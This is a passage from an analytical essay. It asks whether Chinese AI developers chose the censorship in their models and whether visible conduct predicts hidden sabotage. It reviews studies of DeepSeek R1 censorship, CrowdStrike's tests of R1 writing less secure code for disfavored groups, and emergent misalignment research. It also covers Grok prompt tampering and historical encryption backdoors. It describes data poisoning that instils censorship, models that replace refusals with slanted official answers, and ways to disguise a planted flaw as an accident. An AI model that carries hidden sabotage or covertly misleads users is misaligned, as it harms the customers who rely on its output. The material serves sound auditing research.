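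### Restricting more than the law requires

If the law explains only some of a company's restrictions, the rest may be more informative. *Over-compliance* means applying restrictions to more subjects, languages or countries than the law requires. Identifying it requires knowing where the legal duty stops, which isn't entirely clear. Pan and Xu describe the Interim Measures as requiring approval for all Chinese-developed models before release, but they present the filing duty in Article 17 as applying to providers of services to the public. On that narrower reading, a developer may not need to censor published weights.

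In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the published version of DeepSeek's R1 and collected about 10,030 English prompts that it censored but three American models didn't treat as unsafe. R1 openly refused 2.7 percent of these prompts. For the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China.

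English answers from a downloaded model look like a strong case of over-compliance, since few of their readers are in China. The innocent explanation is that DeepSeek also needed a model for its own chatbot, and publishing the same weights was easier than training a second version for foreigners.

DeepSeek's other models censored far less than R1 did. Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to DeepSeek-V3, released a month before R1, and it censored only 13.4 percent of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored 0.3 percent or less. These figures exaggerate the differences, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censors. Even so, it is hard to see how one legal requirement could produce such different results. Either the rules cover published weights and DeepSeek ignored them for its small models, or they don't and DeepSeek went beyond them with R1, whether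 deliberately or for convenience.

The low figures for the distilled models are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that R1's censorship carries over to them. The examples used for distillation may explain the discrepancy. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, so censorship passes easily to a new model if the training data include it. In a more recent test, censorship also did not carry over when the American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, though CTGT tested only that one pair of models.

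If DeepSeek had been determined to spread the official line abroad, it could have put a few dozen answers repeating that line into the training data for its small models. The evidence suggests that it either didn't bother or deliberately kept such answers out. Either would be mild evidence that DeepSeek wasn't eager to spread the official line.

A restriction on a harmless subject may not be the developer's choice. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China. The model named Xi Jinping, and a filter then replaced the answer with an error message. Probably nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba decided that these facts were subversive. A crude filter or imprecise training can extend a restriction well past its purpose. In the Taiwan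 experiment, the added examples also increased censorship on other sensitive subjects.

DeepSeek also censors less than the state does in some areas. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each connected to at least one article the authorities had suppressed. R1 gave no answer on 12 of them. On another 72, about 11 percent, its reasoning addressed the topic but its final answer didn't mention it. The researchers found neither kind of censorship on topics about the environment, rural issues, technology or science, although censors had removed articles on all of these. A company trying to please the state in every way would presumably have censored more of these topics.

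### Differences between companies under the same law

Ablove and colleagues found that companies subject to the same law differ in what their chatbots restrict, which suggests that the law doesn't dictate every refusal. In March 2025 they put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, repeating each question five times in English and in two forms of written Chinese. By reading the traffic between the chatbot and their computers, they could see when a separate filter had blocked a question or an answer. Baidu's chatbot blocked 74 percent of the English questions at least once, Kimi 46 percent, DeepSeek 35 percent, Qwen 20 percent and ByteDance's Doubao 4 percent.

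The filters also blocked content for users abroad, working the same way on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. As with R1's weights, the developer may have complied in more places than the rules required, or running one service for everybody may just have been cheapest.

The differences show that Chinese companies have considerable discretion. Baidu's filters restricted the most and ByteDance's the least, but this ranking may not show which company is most eager to please the government, because Ablove and colleagues left out refusals that come from the model itself. A company whose model refuses reliably has less need of a filter. In the classification test by Liu and colleagues, ByteDance's Doubao was the only Chinese model that sometimes refused even to label a request, and it did so only for requests about political mobilization in China. The two groups tested different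 versions of Doubao, more than a year apart, but the comparison suggests that a company with a light filter can still have a strict model.

Pan and Xu's results show the same problem with ranking. BaiChuan's model refused far more often than DeepSeek's, but only about 8 percent of its answers missed every key fact, compared with about 22 percent of DeepSeek's. Someone worried about deception should probably prefer BaiChuan's open refusals, even though BaiChuan looks worse on refusal rate, the more familiar measure.

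A company can also change its methods over time, as Alibaba seems to have done with its Qwen models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, recorded how often models that can describe images refused and how often they advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject, for example by calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training center. Across four generations of Qwen, the share of answers advancing the government's account rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent. Refusals fell from 9.0 percent in the first generation to 2.0 percent in the third, then rose to 4.6 percent in the fourth.

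Yang and colleagues used AI models as judges and checked them against three human experts on a sample of 200 answers. The main judge missed more than half of the slanted answers that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher. The trend is less certain because it rests on four models that also differ in size, and the last has a different architecture.

All four generations appeared after the Interim Measures took effect, so the introduction of those rules can't explain the change. Tougher enforcement in 2025 might explain it. Commercial pressure might too, since customers dislike refusals and a fluent official answer could satisfy both them and the regulator. New training data could also have shifted the answers without anyone at Alibaba intending it. The two non-Chinese models gave slanted answers in 6.4 percent of Chinese conversations and 1.6 percent of English ones,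 which suggests that Chinese-language text itself has some influence.

If Alibaba did choose to replace refusals with slanted answers, that choice would reveal more about its willingness to build in hidden behavior than the original refusals did. The company would have moved from a way of complying that users could see to one that many of them can't. That is closer to hidden behavior, though still some distance from sabotaging a customer's code. The published results are much stronger evidence that the models changed than that Alibaba chose the change.

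### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the questions regulators use to test models and their correspondence with developers. An auditor could then compare each refusal with what the authorities had asked for. The auditor would learn little about the company from refusals on tested questions, but more from a consistent pattern of restrictions on subjects no official had raised, especially if the company kept those restrictions after customers complained.

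Testing many companies' models before and after each change in the rules would also help. Pan and Xu had only one Chinese model from before the Interim Measures. A relaxation would be more informative than a new restriction, because companies that had censored reluctantly would have a reason to stop, and those that continued could no longer explain it by pointing to the rules.

In the meantime, observers can watch what developers release abroad. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they tested the retrained model with their own prompts. DeepSeek could presumably do the same for its foreign users at modest cost. If it never does, that is some evidence that it doesn't mind the restrictions, though it may also fear how the government would react to an uncensored model with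 its name on it. Releasing such a model despite that risk would be better evidence of a Chinese company's independence than any statement of its values.

Training records could be the most direct evidence of whether the refusals were the developer's own choice. Instructions to the people who write and rate example answers would show whether the company had asked for refusals, for the official position or for neither, and internal messages might show why. An inspector would need to see the examples as well as a summary of them, because 30 answers among 1,000 were enough to make a model censor nearly every question about Taiwan.

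## Can an open value choice produce hidden effects nobody planned?

Training a model to refuse questions about Tibet might also change how well it writes software for a customer in Tibet. To that customer, the effect would look very much like a backdoor, but if nobody had planned it, it would be almost no evidence that the developer was willing to build one.

The best-known possible example is the insecure code that DeepSeek's R1 wrote in CrowdStrike's tests. Three episodes involving xAI's Grok make a useful comparison, because xAI publicly explained each one and blamed two on someone changing Grok's instructions.

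### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model without DeepSeek's app or filters and gave it 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as cryptography and database access. In the system prompt, CrowdStrike told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added whom the code was for. These descriptions combined a type of customer, such as a financial institution, with a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". CrowdStrike tried 121 of these configurations on every task and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

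A second language model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst scored 85 of them as a check, and the model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The customer's identity was irrelevant to every task, so it shouldn't have affected the code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, but didn't publish the rates for those prompts. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them.

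The increase for Tibet is 8.2 percentage points. As a share of the baseline, it is

(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 0.43

or about 43 percent. CrowdStrike rounded this to "almost 50%" and wrote in its introduction that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%". The rounding of the baseline may explain part of the difference, since a true figure of 18.5 percent would make the increase 47 percent. The press then dropped the qualification. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* turned a maximum into a typical result, and "injects" suggests a deliberate act. In fact, nearly three quarters of R1's answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable by CrowdStrike's measure.

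### How much of the increase is political

Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most egregious results. It published only one rate for a sensitive topic, and that was for a very specific scenario. Uren assumed that scenarios involving Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers had produced less striking numbers.

Figures published two months earlier give some support to this suspicion. A Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's work, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, said that 22.8 percent of R1's answers contained flaws when the request was simply for an industrial control system. If both sets of figures come from the same tests, the control system accounts for 3.8 percentage points of the increase and Tibet for only 4.4. That makes the code for Tibet about 19 percent more likely to be vulnerable than the code for other control systems.

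The Post also reported a rate of 42.1 percent for control systems run by the Islamic State, much higher than the rate for Tibet. Many governments besides Beijing oppose the Islamic State. R1 may therefore write worse code for any customer that its training data describe as bad, a pattern one would not expect from sabotage aimed at China's particular enemies.

Chance could also explain some of the differences. Each configuration produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, where the baseline rate would give 47 or 48. If the answers are independent, a gap that large should occur by chance about 3 times in 100. But CrowdStrike had about 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, so three or four such gaps should appear even in an unbiased model. It called several of its results statistically significant but did not say whether it had corrected for the number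 of comparisons.

Research on other models shows how easily this kind of variation arises. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote code for people of different demographic backgrounds. An automated scanner found 48 security issues in the code for the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for the personas. The worst persona had 48 percent more issues than the neutral prompt, but the researchers saw no systematic pattern. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30.7 million programs from seven models, none of them Chinese, that had been assigned personas with a particular gender, country or occupation. The programs seemed to vary most with the persona's country, but most of the country differences disappeared once the researchers corrected for sampling noise. They measured whether the code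 worked and how it was written, but not its security. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that even typos and paraphrases can make a model's code vulnerable.

Still, chance doesn't easily explain why the significant results included Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. CrowdStrike also found much the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller model distilled from R1.

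### Attempts to find the effect again

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz describes trying four approaches with a colleague. They compared two of CrowdStrike's main triggers with a control prompt on 20 tasks, five times each, first with a judge that scored from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also gave R1 programming problems unrelated to security and ran 282 samples from an existing security benchmark, which checks code with a scanner instead of a language model. They noticed no difference in any test.

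This result is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it sounds. With 100 answers per prompt, a real increase in vulnerable code from 19 to 27 percent would reach conventional statistical significance less than a third of the time. In one of the experiments, the judge rated 85 percent of R1's code vulnerable without any trigger, so a trigger could have raised that rate by at most 15 percentage points. The researchers also said that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

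The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, along with three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, found that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency, and Claude did not. DeepSeek's vulnerability score rose by 20 percent at most, while Qwen3-Coder's rose by 130 percent. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of model and trigger.

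These results don't confirm CrowdStrike's, because a different customer set off the effect. R1 had written its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, so it doesn't seem to have been part of any Chinese plan to weaken code for Americans.

Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, published in October 2026, used a stricter measure, counting an app as exploitable only if a ready-made attack succeeded against the running program. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that 70 percent of the apps for a US defense contractor were exploitable, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Asking for secure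 code didn't close the gap for the US contractor. However, Hirundo tested only one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's researchers said they didn't have enough information to determine why R1's code varied. They suggested *emergent misalignment* as an alternative to deliberate sabotage. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover.

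The term "emergent misalignment" comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began giving harmful advice and arguing that AI should rule over humans, even in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. So the model seems to have learned something general from what the examples implied about the assistant's motives, not just from the bad code.

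CrowdStrike proposes that in R1 the effect spread in the other direction, from political training to code. If training on the Communist Party's positions taught R1 to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, those words in a system prompt might trigger negative behavior in general, including insecure programming. This stretches the original idea somewhat, since DeepSeek's political training would have rewarded refusals and official answers, not harm to the user. CrowdStrike did not test the explanation by giving another model similar political training and checking its code.

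*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that all three security gaps in Qwen3-Coder disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's alignment with the Communist Party. This makes it more likely that the gaps were a side effect of that alignment, because a flaw planted separately would have no obvious reason to disappear with it. But Hirundo has a commercial interest in this result, since it offers such modifications to customers, and in one comparison its modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. Luria nonetheless calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", although Booz Allen had written that the models "did not generate backdoors".

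The smaller model distilled from R1 is harder to explain with CrowdStrike's account. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's distilled models hardly censor, yet one of them was often more biased than R1 in the code it wrote. Distillation may have carried over the negative associations but not the censorship, or political training may not be the cause.

The Post's report raised another innocent possibility, that the code in R1's training data from regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang was worse. A conflict between a rule and a request might also reduce code quality. In one of Booz Allen's tests, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 quoted in its reasoning a rule against military assistance, then wrote the military software anyway, with six references to code packages that don't exist.

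Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, used stronger language than the company's researchers. Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, quotes him warning customers that they may be "unknowingly using a Loyal Language Model". The warning makes sense for customers, who get the same bad code whatever the cause. But it goes too far as a description of DeepSeek, because a secret loyalty requires someone to have intended it.

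### Grok's instructions and Grok's habits

In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line. The change was deliberate and unannounced, and it favored the company's owner. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) lists Grok's reported avoidance of this subject as an example of behavior that reflects a provider's interests.

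In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Musk had promoted similar claims. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, but didn't name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and tighten its review of changes. Again the change was deliberate, but it came to light because it worked so badly that thousands of people saw the off-topic replies.

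By contrast, users noticed Grok 4 consulting Musk's views in July 2025 because it displayed its searches for his posts, for example when they asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it searched for the views of the company or its owner. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this.

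All three explanations came from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a lone employee or the model. Outsiders could confirm what the February instruction said and what Grok searched for in July, but not who had approved the changes in February and May. If xAI's account is true, one person could alter Grok's behavior without permission, which matters to an auditor even if the company's leaders would have rejected the changes. If a senior person did approve the changes, they are direct evidence of xAI's willingness to build in hidden behavior.

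### Telling design from accident

Tests of a model's answers can't show on their own whether a hidden effect was intentional. Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare a model's answers with those of its competitors, and they write that their method detects differences but doesn't determine whether they are intentional. An auditor also has to look at the details of the behavior and estimate a likelihood ratio for each one.

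The precision of the trigger is one such detail. R1's flaws don't look much like a backdoor, since they were common without any trigger and usually absent with one. Grok's February instruction was precise enough to name two people. But Grok's May instruction was deliberate and still affected conversations about almost anything, so an imprecise trigger may only mean that the designer was clumsy. A careful saboteur might prefer a small statistical effect because it is easy to deny.

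It also matters whether the behavior would be useful to anyone. Chinese hackers could in principle exploit weak code written for Tibetan or Uyghur groups. But in one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's payment script for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code. In another, R1 built a website for Uyghurs whose administration page was open to anyone, a flaw the owners could easily notice. The private-data leaks in Hirundo's test would be more useful to a spy. All three Grok episodes favored Musk's interests or opinions, including the one xAI called unintended. If someone benefits from a behavior, that is a reason to investigate, but a model can learn to favor its owner without anyone asking it to.

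Concealment is better evidence of willingness, because people rarely hide effects they don't know about. R1 said its broken payment script followed "PayPal's best practices", but this is weak evidence of deception because language models often describe bad code confidently. xAI didn't disclose its February instruction, but the instruction was in a prompt that Grok would show to anyone who asked. In July, Grok's searches for Musk's opinions were in plain view, which makes xAI's explanation of that episode more believable, since a person who wanted Grok to follow Musk secretly would probably have hidden the searches.

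The strongest evidence would come from training data and internal records. xAI could date the May change to a particular morning because somebody had edited a prompt, and it can presumably tell from its logs who did it. For R1, an inspector would look for training examples that paired Tibet or Falun Gong with flawed code, or for instructions to reward such answers. Finding either would all but prove sabotage. If complete records contained only political refusals and official answers, CrowdStrike's explanation would become much more likely. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't make this check.

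They can, however, repeat CrowdStrike's original test on DeepSeek's newer models. DeepSeek has had reason to know about the problem since September 2025, when the Post asked it for comment and, according to Tom's Hardware, got no reply. If a developer has heard about an accidental flaw and could fix it, but leaves it in later models, the flaw becomes partly the developer's choice.

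## Does a company's open conduct predict its secret conduct?

Outsiders know little about what DeepSeek or Anthropic has done in secret, so we can't use either company to test whether public conduct predicts secret conduct. Several other technology companies are more useful because reporters, researchers or investigators eventually discovered things the companies hadn't disclosed. Some of these companies openly obeyed a government, some seemed independent of governments, and some resisted them.

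Most of the companies' hidden acts involved surveillance, censorship or weakened encryption. These acts resemble hidden behavior in a model because someone changed or repurposed a product or service without telling the people who relied on it.

### Companies that complied openly

In 2005 the internet calling company Skype announced a joint venture with TOM Online, a Chinese wireless company, to offer a Chinese version of its software, TOM-Skype. By 2006 it was clear that the program censored text messages. Skype acknowledged the filter but said that blocked messages were "simply discarded and not displayed or transmitted anywhere".

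*Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve, 2008) showed that this assurance was false. When a message contained a listed keyword, TOM-Skype uploaded a copy to a server in China. TOM Online had secured its eight servers poorly, so Villeneuve, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, could download the logs and decrypt them with a key stored on the same machines. The logs from August and September 2008 held 166,766 different messages from 44,254 usernames. Some came from ordinary Skype users who had written to TOM-Skype users.

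Some of the logged messages said only "123" or "thank you", so Villeneuve suspected that the system also picked out particular users. He did not conclude that surveillance was the aim, although Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, wrote in the report's foreword that the purpose "seems obvious". It's also unclear how much Skype knew. Its owner, eBay, began its response by pointing out that TOM Online was the majority partner in the venture, according to CircleID (2008). Skype may have passed on its partner's assurance without checking it.

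WeChat, the Chinese company Tencent's messaging app, openly operates under China's content rules and censors accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) investigated whether Tencent also analyzed files that foreign users sent to each other. The researchers found no censorship between foreign accounts, so they couldn't observe any such analysis directly. But they could observe a list that WeChat used to block files sent to Chinese accounts. It contained hashes, short codes computed from the contents of files that WeChat had judged sensitive.

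The researchers made 20 pairs of images, each pairing a politically sensitive image with a harmless one that had the same hash, using a known weakness in WeChat's hashing method. They sent the sensitive images between accounts registered in Canada, and a minute later sent the harmless ones to a group that included a Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images, but blocked none when the researchers didn't send the sensitive images first. WeChat must therefore have analyzed the sensitive images and added their hashes to its blocklist, even though no Chinese account had received them.

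Foreign users were helping build China's censorship system, with no sign of it in their own conversations. Tencent's policies didn't make this clear, and the company didn't answer Citizen Lab's questions about it.

In June 2020, the American video-meeting company Zoom publicly admitted ending three of four meetings about the Tiananmen crackdown, according to Amnesty International's *China* (2020). It restored the activists' accounts and said its response "should not have impacted users outside of mainland China". At that point, Zoom appeared to have over-complied and then corrected its mistake.

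That December, US prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China with conspiring to disrupt the meetings at the direction of Chinese officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, the employee's co-conspirators allegedly opened accounts in other people's names, including those of dissidents, and used them to fake evidence that the meetings involved terrorism or child abuse. The employee then allegedly used this evidence to persuade executives in the United States to shut the meetings down. The employee was not in US custody when prosecutors announced the charges.

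If the Justice Department's allegations are true, Zoom's American executives were among the people deceived. But the company had made private commitments of its own. Zoom disclosed in *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020) that China had blocked its service in September 2019 and that its staff, including the chief executive, had met Chinese officials the next month to get it restored. Zoom gave the officials a "rectification plan", which mentioned political and religious meetings that Zoom had already shut down. The plan also proposed technology to detect and end illegal meetings hosted in China, but Zoom says it never developed that technology.

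These three cases partly support the House committee's view of DeepSeek. In each, the hidden activity went beyond the visible censorship, used some of the same staff or systems, and concerned much the same political subjects. But nobody found TOM Online, Tencent or Zoom sabotaging a customer's work for the Chinese government. The cases are therefore some evidence that an openly censoring company may do more censorship or surveillance than it admits, but weaker evidence that it would plant flaws in a customer's software.

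### Companies that seemed independent

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, sold its products to more than 120 countries and benefited from Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both agencies' internal histories of the operation. The Post's 2020 account, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, describes how the agencies sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else.

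The cooperation began well before the sale. In 1951 Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved. American officials also considered asking him to alter the machines, but his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, thought he would refuse. But by 1967 Crypto was selling an electronic model whose inner workings had been designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. Hagelin seems to have become more willing to cooperate over those 16 years as he came to depend on outside help with electronics.

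The NSA's idea was to make a machine produce characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. According to the BND's history, a weakness in later designs had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if somebody found it, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". An AI developer with similar skill and patience could try to make a planted flaw look like a side effect of training, so a flaw that looks accidental is only limited evidence of innocence.

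Most of Crypto's employees didn't know who owned the company. Some of its engineers noticed that the encryption was weak, and managers stopped them from fixing it. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer who had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that NSA officials worried they couldn't break it. It went into 50 machines before executives noticed, and the company sold those machines to banks so that foreign governments wouldn't get them.

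RSA, an American security company, also had a reputation for independence. In the 1990s it had campaigned against the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would have let the US government read users' communications. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA later arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. According to CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, Reuters reported that the money was for making the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in RSA's Bsafe toolkit, which other companies built into their products.

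Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't predict. Dual_EC computes its numbers from two published points on a mathematical curve. Someone who chose those points could know a secret relationship between them and use it to predict later output from a short sample. The numbers would look close to random to everyone else.

RSA denied entering a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator. In a statement published by GeekWire, it said it chose Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in efforts to improve encryption. That could be true even if the NSA paid RSA. IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal* attributes the story of the contract to two anonymous sources and puts the payment at more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year.

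RSA's later conduct is harder to excuse, whatever the company knew in 2004. Two Microsoft researchers publicly pointed out in 2007 that Dual_EC could contain a backdoor. RSA left its customers exposed for six more years and stopped using Dual_EC as the default only in September 2013, after the US standards agency withdrew its support.

Crypto and RSA are closer to what people fear from an AI developer than the openly compliant companies are. Both sold a product that seemed to work normally but contained a weakness that a particular government could exploit. Neither visibly censored anything, so a buyer judging suppliers by their visible value choices would have had no reason to avoid them. The Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto because they suspected its ties to the West, so in this case asking whom the company might serve worked better than looking at its public conduct.

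### Companies that resisted

In 2007 Yahoo challenged a US government demand to search particular email accounts without a warrant. It lost in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and again on appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. The Intercept (2014) reported that the government at one point threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day.

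Both courts worked in secret, and the public didn't learn that Yahoo was the challenger until 2013, so outsiders in 2008 would have had no open stance to judge. Yahoo's resistance may be better evidence of its convictions because it couldn't expect praise from customers.

It still didn't predict what the company would do seven years later. In a story Fortune carried as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016), Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly written a program in 2015 to search all incoming email for characters that US intelligence officials had specified. Two former employees and a third person who knew about the events told Reuters that Yahoo's executives had decided not to fight the order partly because they thought they would lose.

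The executives also left out Yahoo's security team, which found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned after learning that the chief executive had approved it. According to Reuters' sources, Stamos told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

Yahoo's leadership had changed since 2008, but its court defeat that year may have mattered more. A company that has lost in court under the threat of very large fines has less reason to fight again. Yahoo may have objected to surveillance just as strongly in 2015 but been much less willing to resist it.

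Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, resisted in 2013 when the FBI demanded encryption keys that could have exposed all its users' traffic. Its owner, Ladar Levison, gave up the keys after a judge imposed daily fines, and then closed the service. In 2016, Apple openly refused to write a program for breaking into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI dropped the case after another company unlocked the phone, as Fortune reported, so nobody found out whether Apple would have obeyed a final order.

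None of these companies seems to have secretly imposed limits it couldn't win openly, as Emil Michael feared Anthropic would. Yahoo first resisted the government and then reportedly helped it in secret. Lavabit shut down openly, and no evidence has emerged that Apple retaliated against the FBI through its products. This mildly supports Judge Lin's view, though three companies are too few to show how often such sabotage happens.

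### Why the cases don't give a rate

The eight companies fit into a simple table:

| Open stance | Hidden act reported | No hidden act known |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with government demands | TOM-Skype, WeChat, Zoom | No company in this group |
| Seemed independent or resisted | Crypto AG, RSA, Yahoo | Lavabit, Apple |

The evidence behind these entries varies. Crypto's owners documented their own operation, and Citizen Lab measured what TOM-Skype and WeChat did. RSA and Yahoo dispute the reports about them, and the Zoom entry is based on an unproven criminal complaint and the company's own disclosures.

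All three openly compliant companies have a reported hidden act, compared with three of the other five. Researchers rarely publish reports about companies that censor openly and do nothing else, so the top right cell is empty even though many such companies probably exist. These counts therefore don't show that compliant companies are more likely to hide things.

Uneven scrutiny could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 companies comply openly and 1,000 resist, and 100 in each group have done something in secret. If investigators examine half of the compliant companies but only a tenth of the resisters, and miss nothing in those they examine, they will expose about 50 compliant companies and 10 resisters. Compliant companies will appear five times as likely to hide things, although the true rates are equal. Citizen Lab had been studying WeChat's censorship for years when it tested the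 foreign accounts, and an app that nobody suspected of censorship might never have been tested that way.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Reporters and readers are more surprised when spies turn out to own a neutral Swiss company than when a censored messaging service keeps logs. Cases like Crypto's are therefore easier to remember and more likely to appear in a list like this one. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

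Even a company that has been investigated may be in the wrong column of the table. After Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, the publicity led the Swiss federal police to investigate. Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information about the company's ownership from the fall of 1993, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. But it didn't tell its political superiors. The police had to stop without establishing who owned the company, according to a translation of the committee's summary in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Anyone drawing up the table in 1996 might reasonably have listed Crypto as investigated and not shown to have done anything.

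Information about other companies is still missing. Former Western intelligence officials told the Post that the CIA later bought a second encryption company and supported a third, but the agencies' histories give no details about either. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec, another Swiss company, had sold weakened devices to the Swiss government. Omnisec had dissolved two years earlier.

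Most of the exposures also depended on luck or a leak. TOM Online left its servers open, Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's encryption program, and former employees talked about Yahoo. Outsiders discovered only one of the eight hidden acts, WeChat's, through an experiment designed to look for it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent companies that were careless or had unhappy employees.

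The cases still rule out some simple claims. Crypto shows that apparent independence doesn't guarantee honest products, and TOM-Skype shows that a company can admit to censorship while misleading users about how it works. But the likelihood ratio for an open stance depends on how common that stance is among companies that hide things and among companies that don't, and nobody has an unbiased count for either group.

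### Whether misconduct carries across settings

Studies of ordinary misconduct have much larger samples, and some cover a whole profession instead of a list of scandals. They address the related question of whether people or companies that break rules once are more likely to break them again or to break different ones.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined regulatory records of all financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory sanction or a settled customer dispute. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser.

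These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If 7 percent of advisers have a record and they offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35 percent of new offenders. Because few advisers offend in any one period, about 7 percent of those who don't offend will also have a record:

likelihood ratio ≈ 35% ÷ 7% = 5

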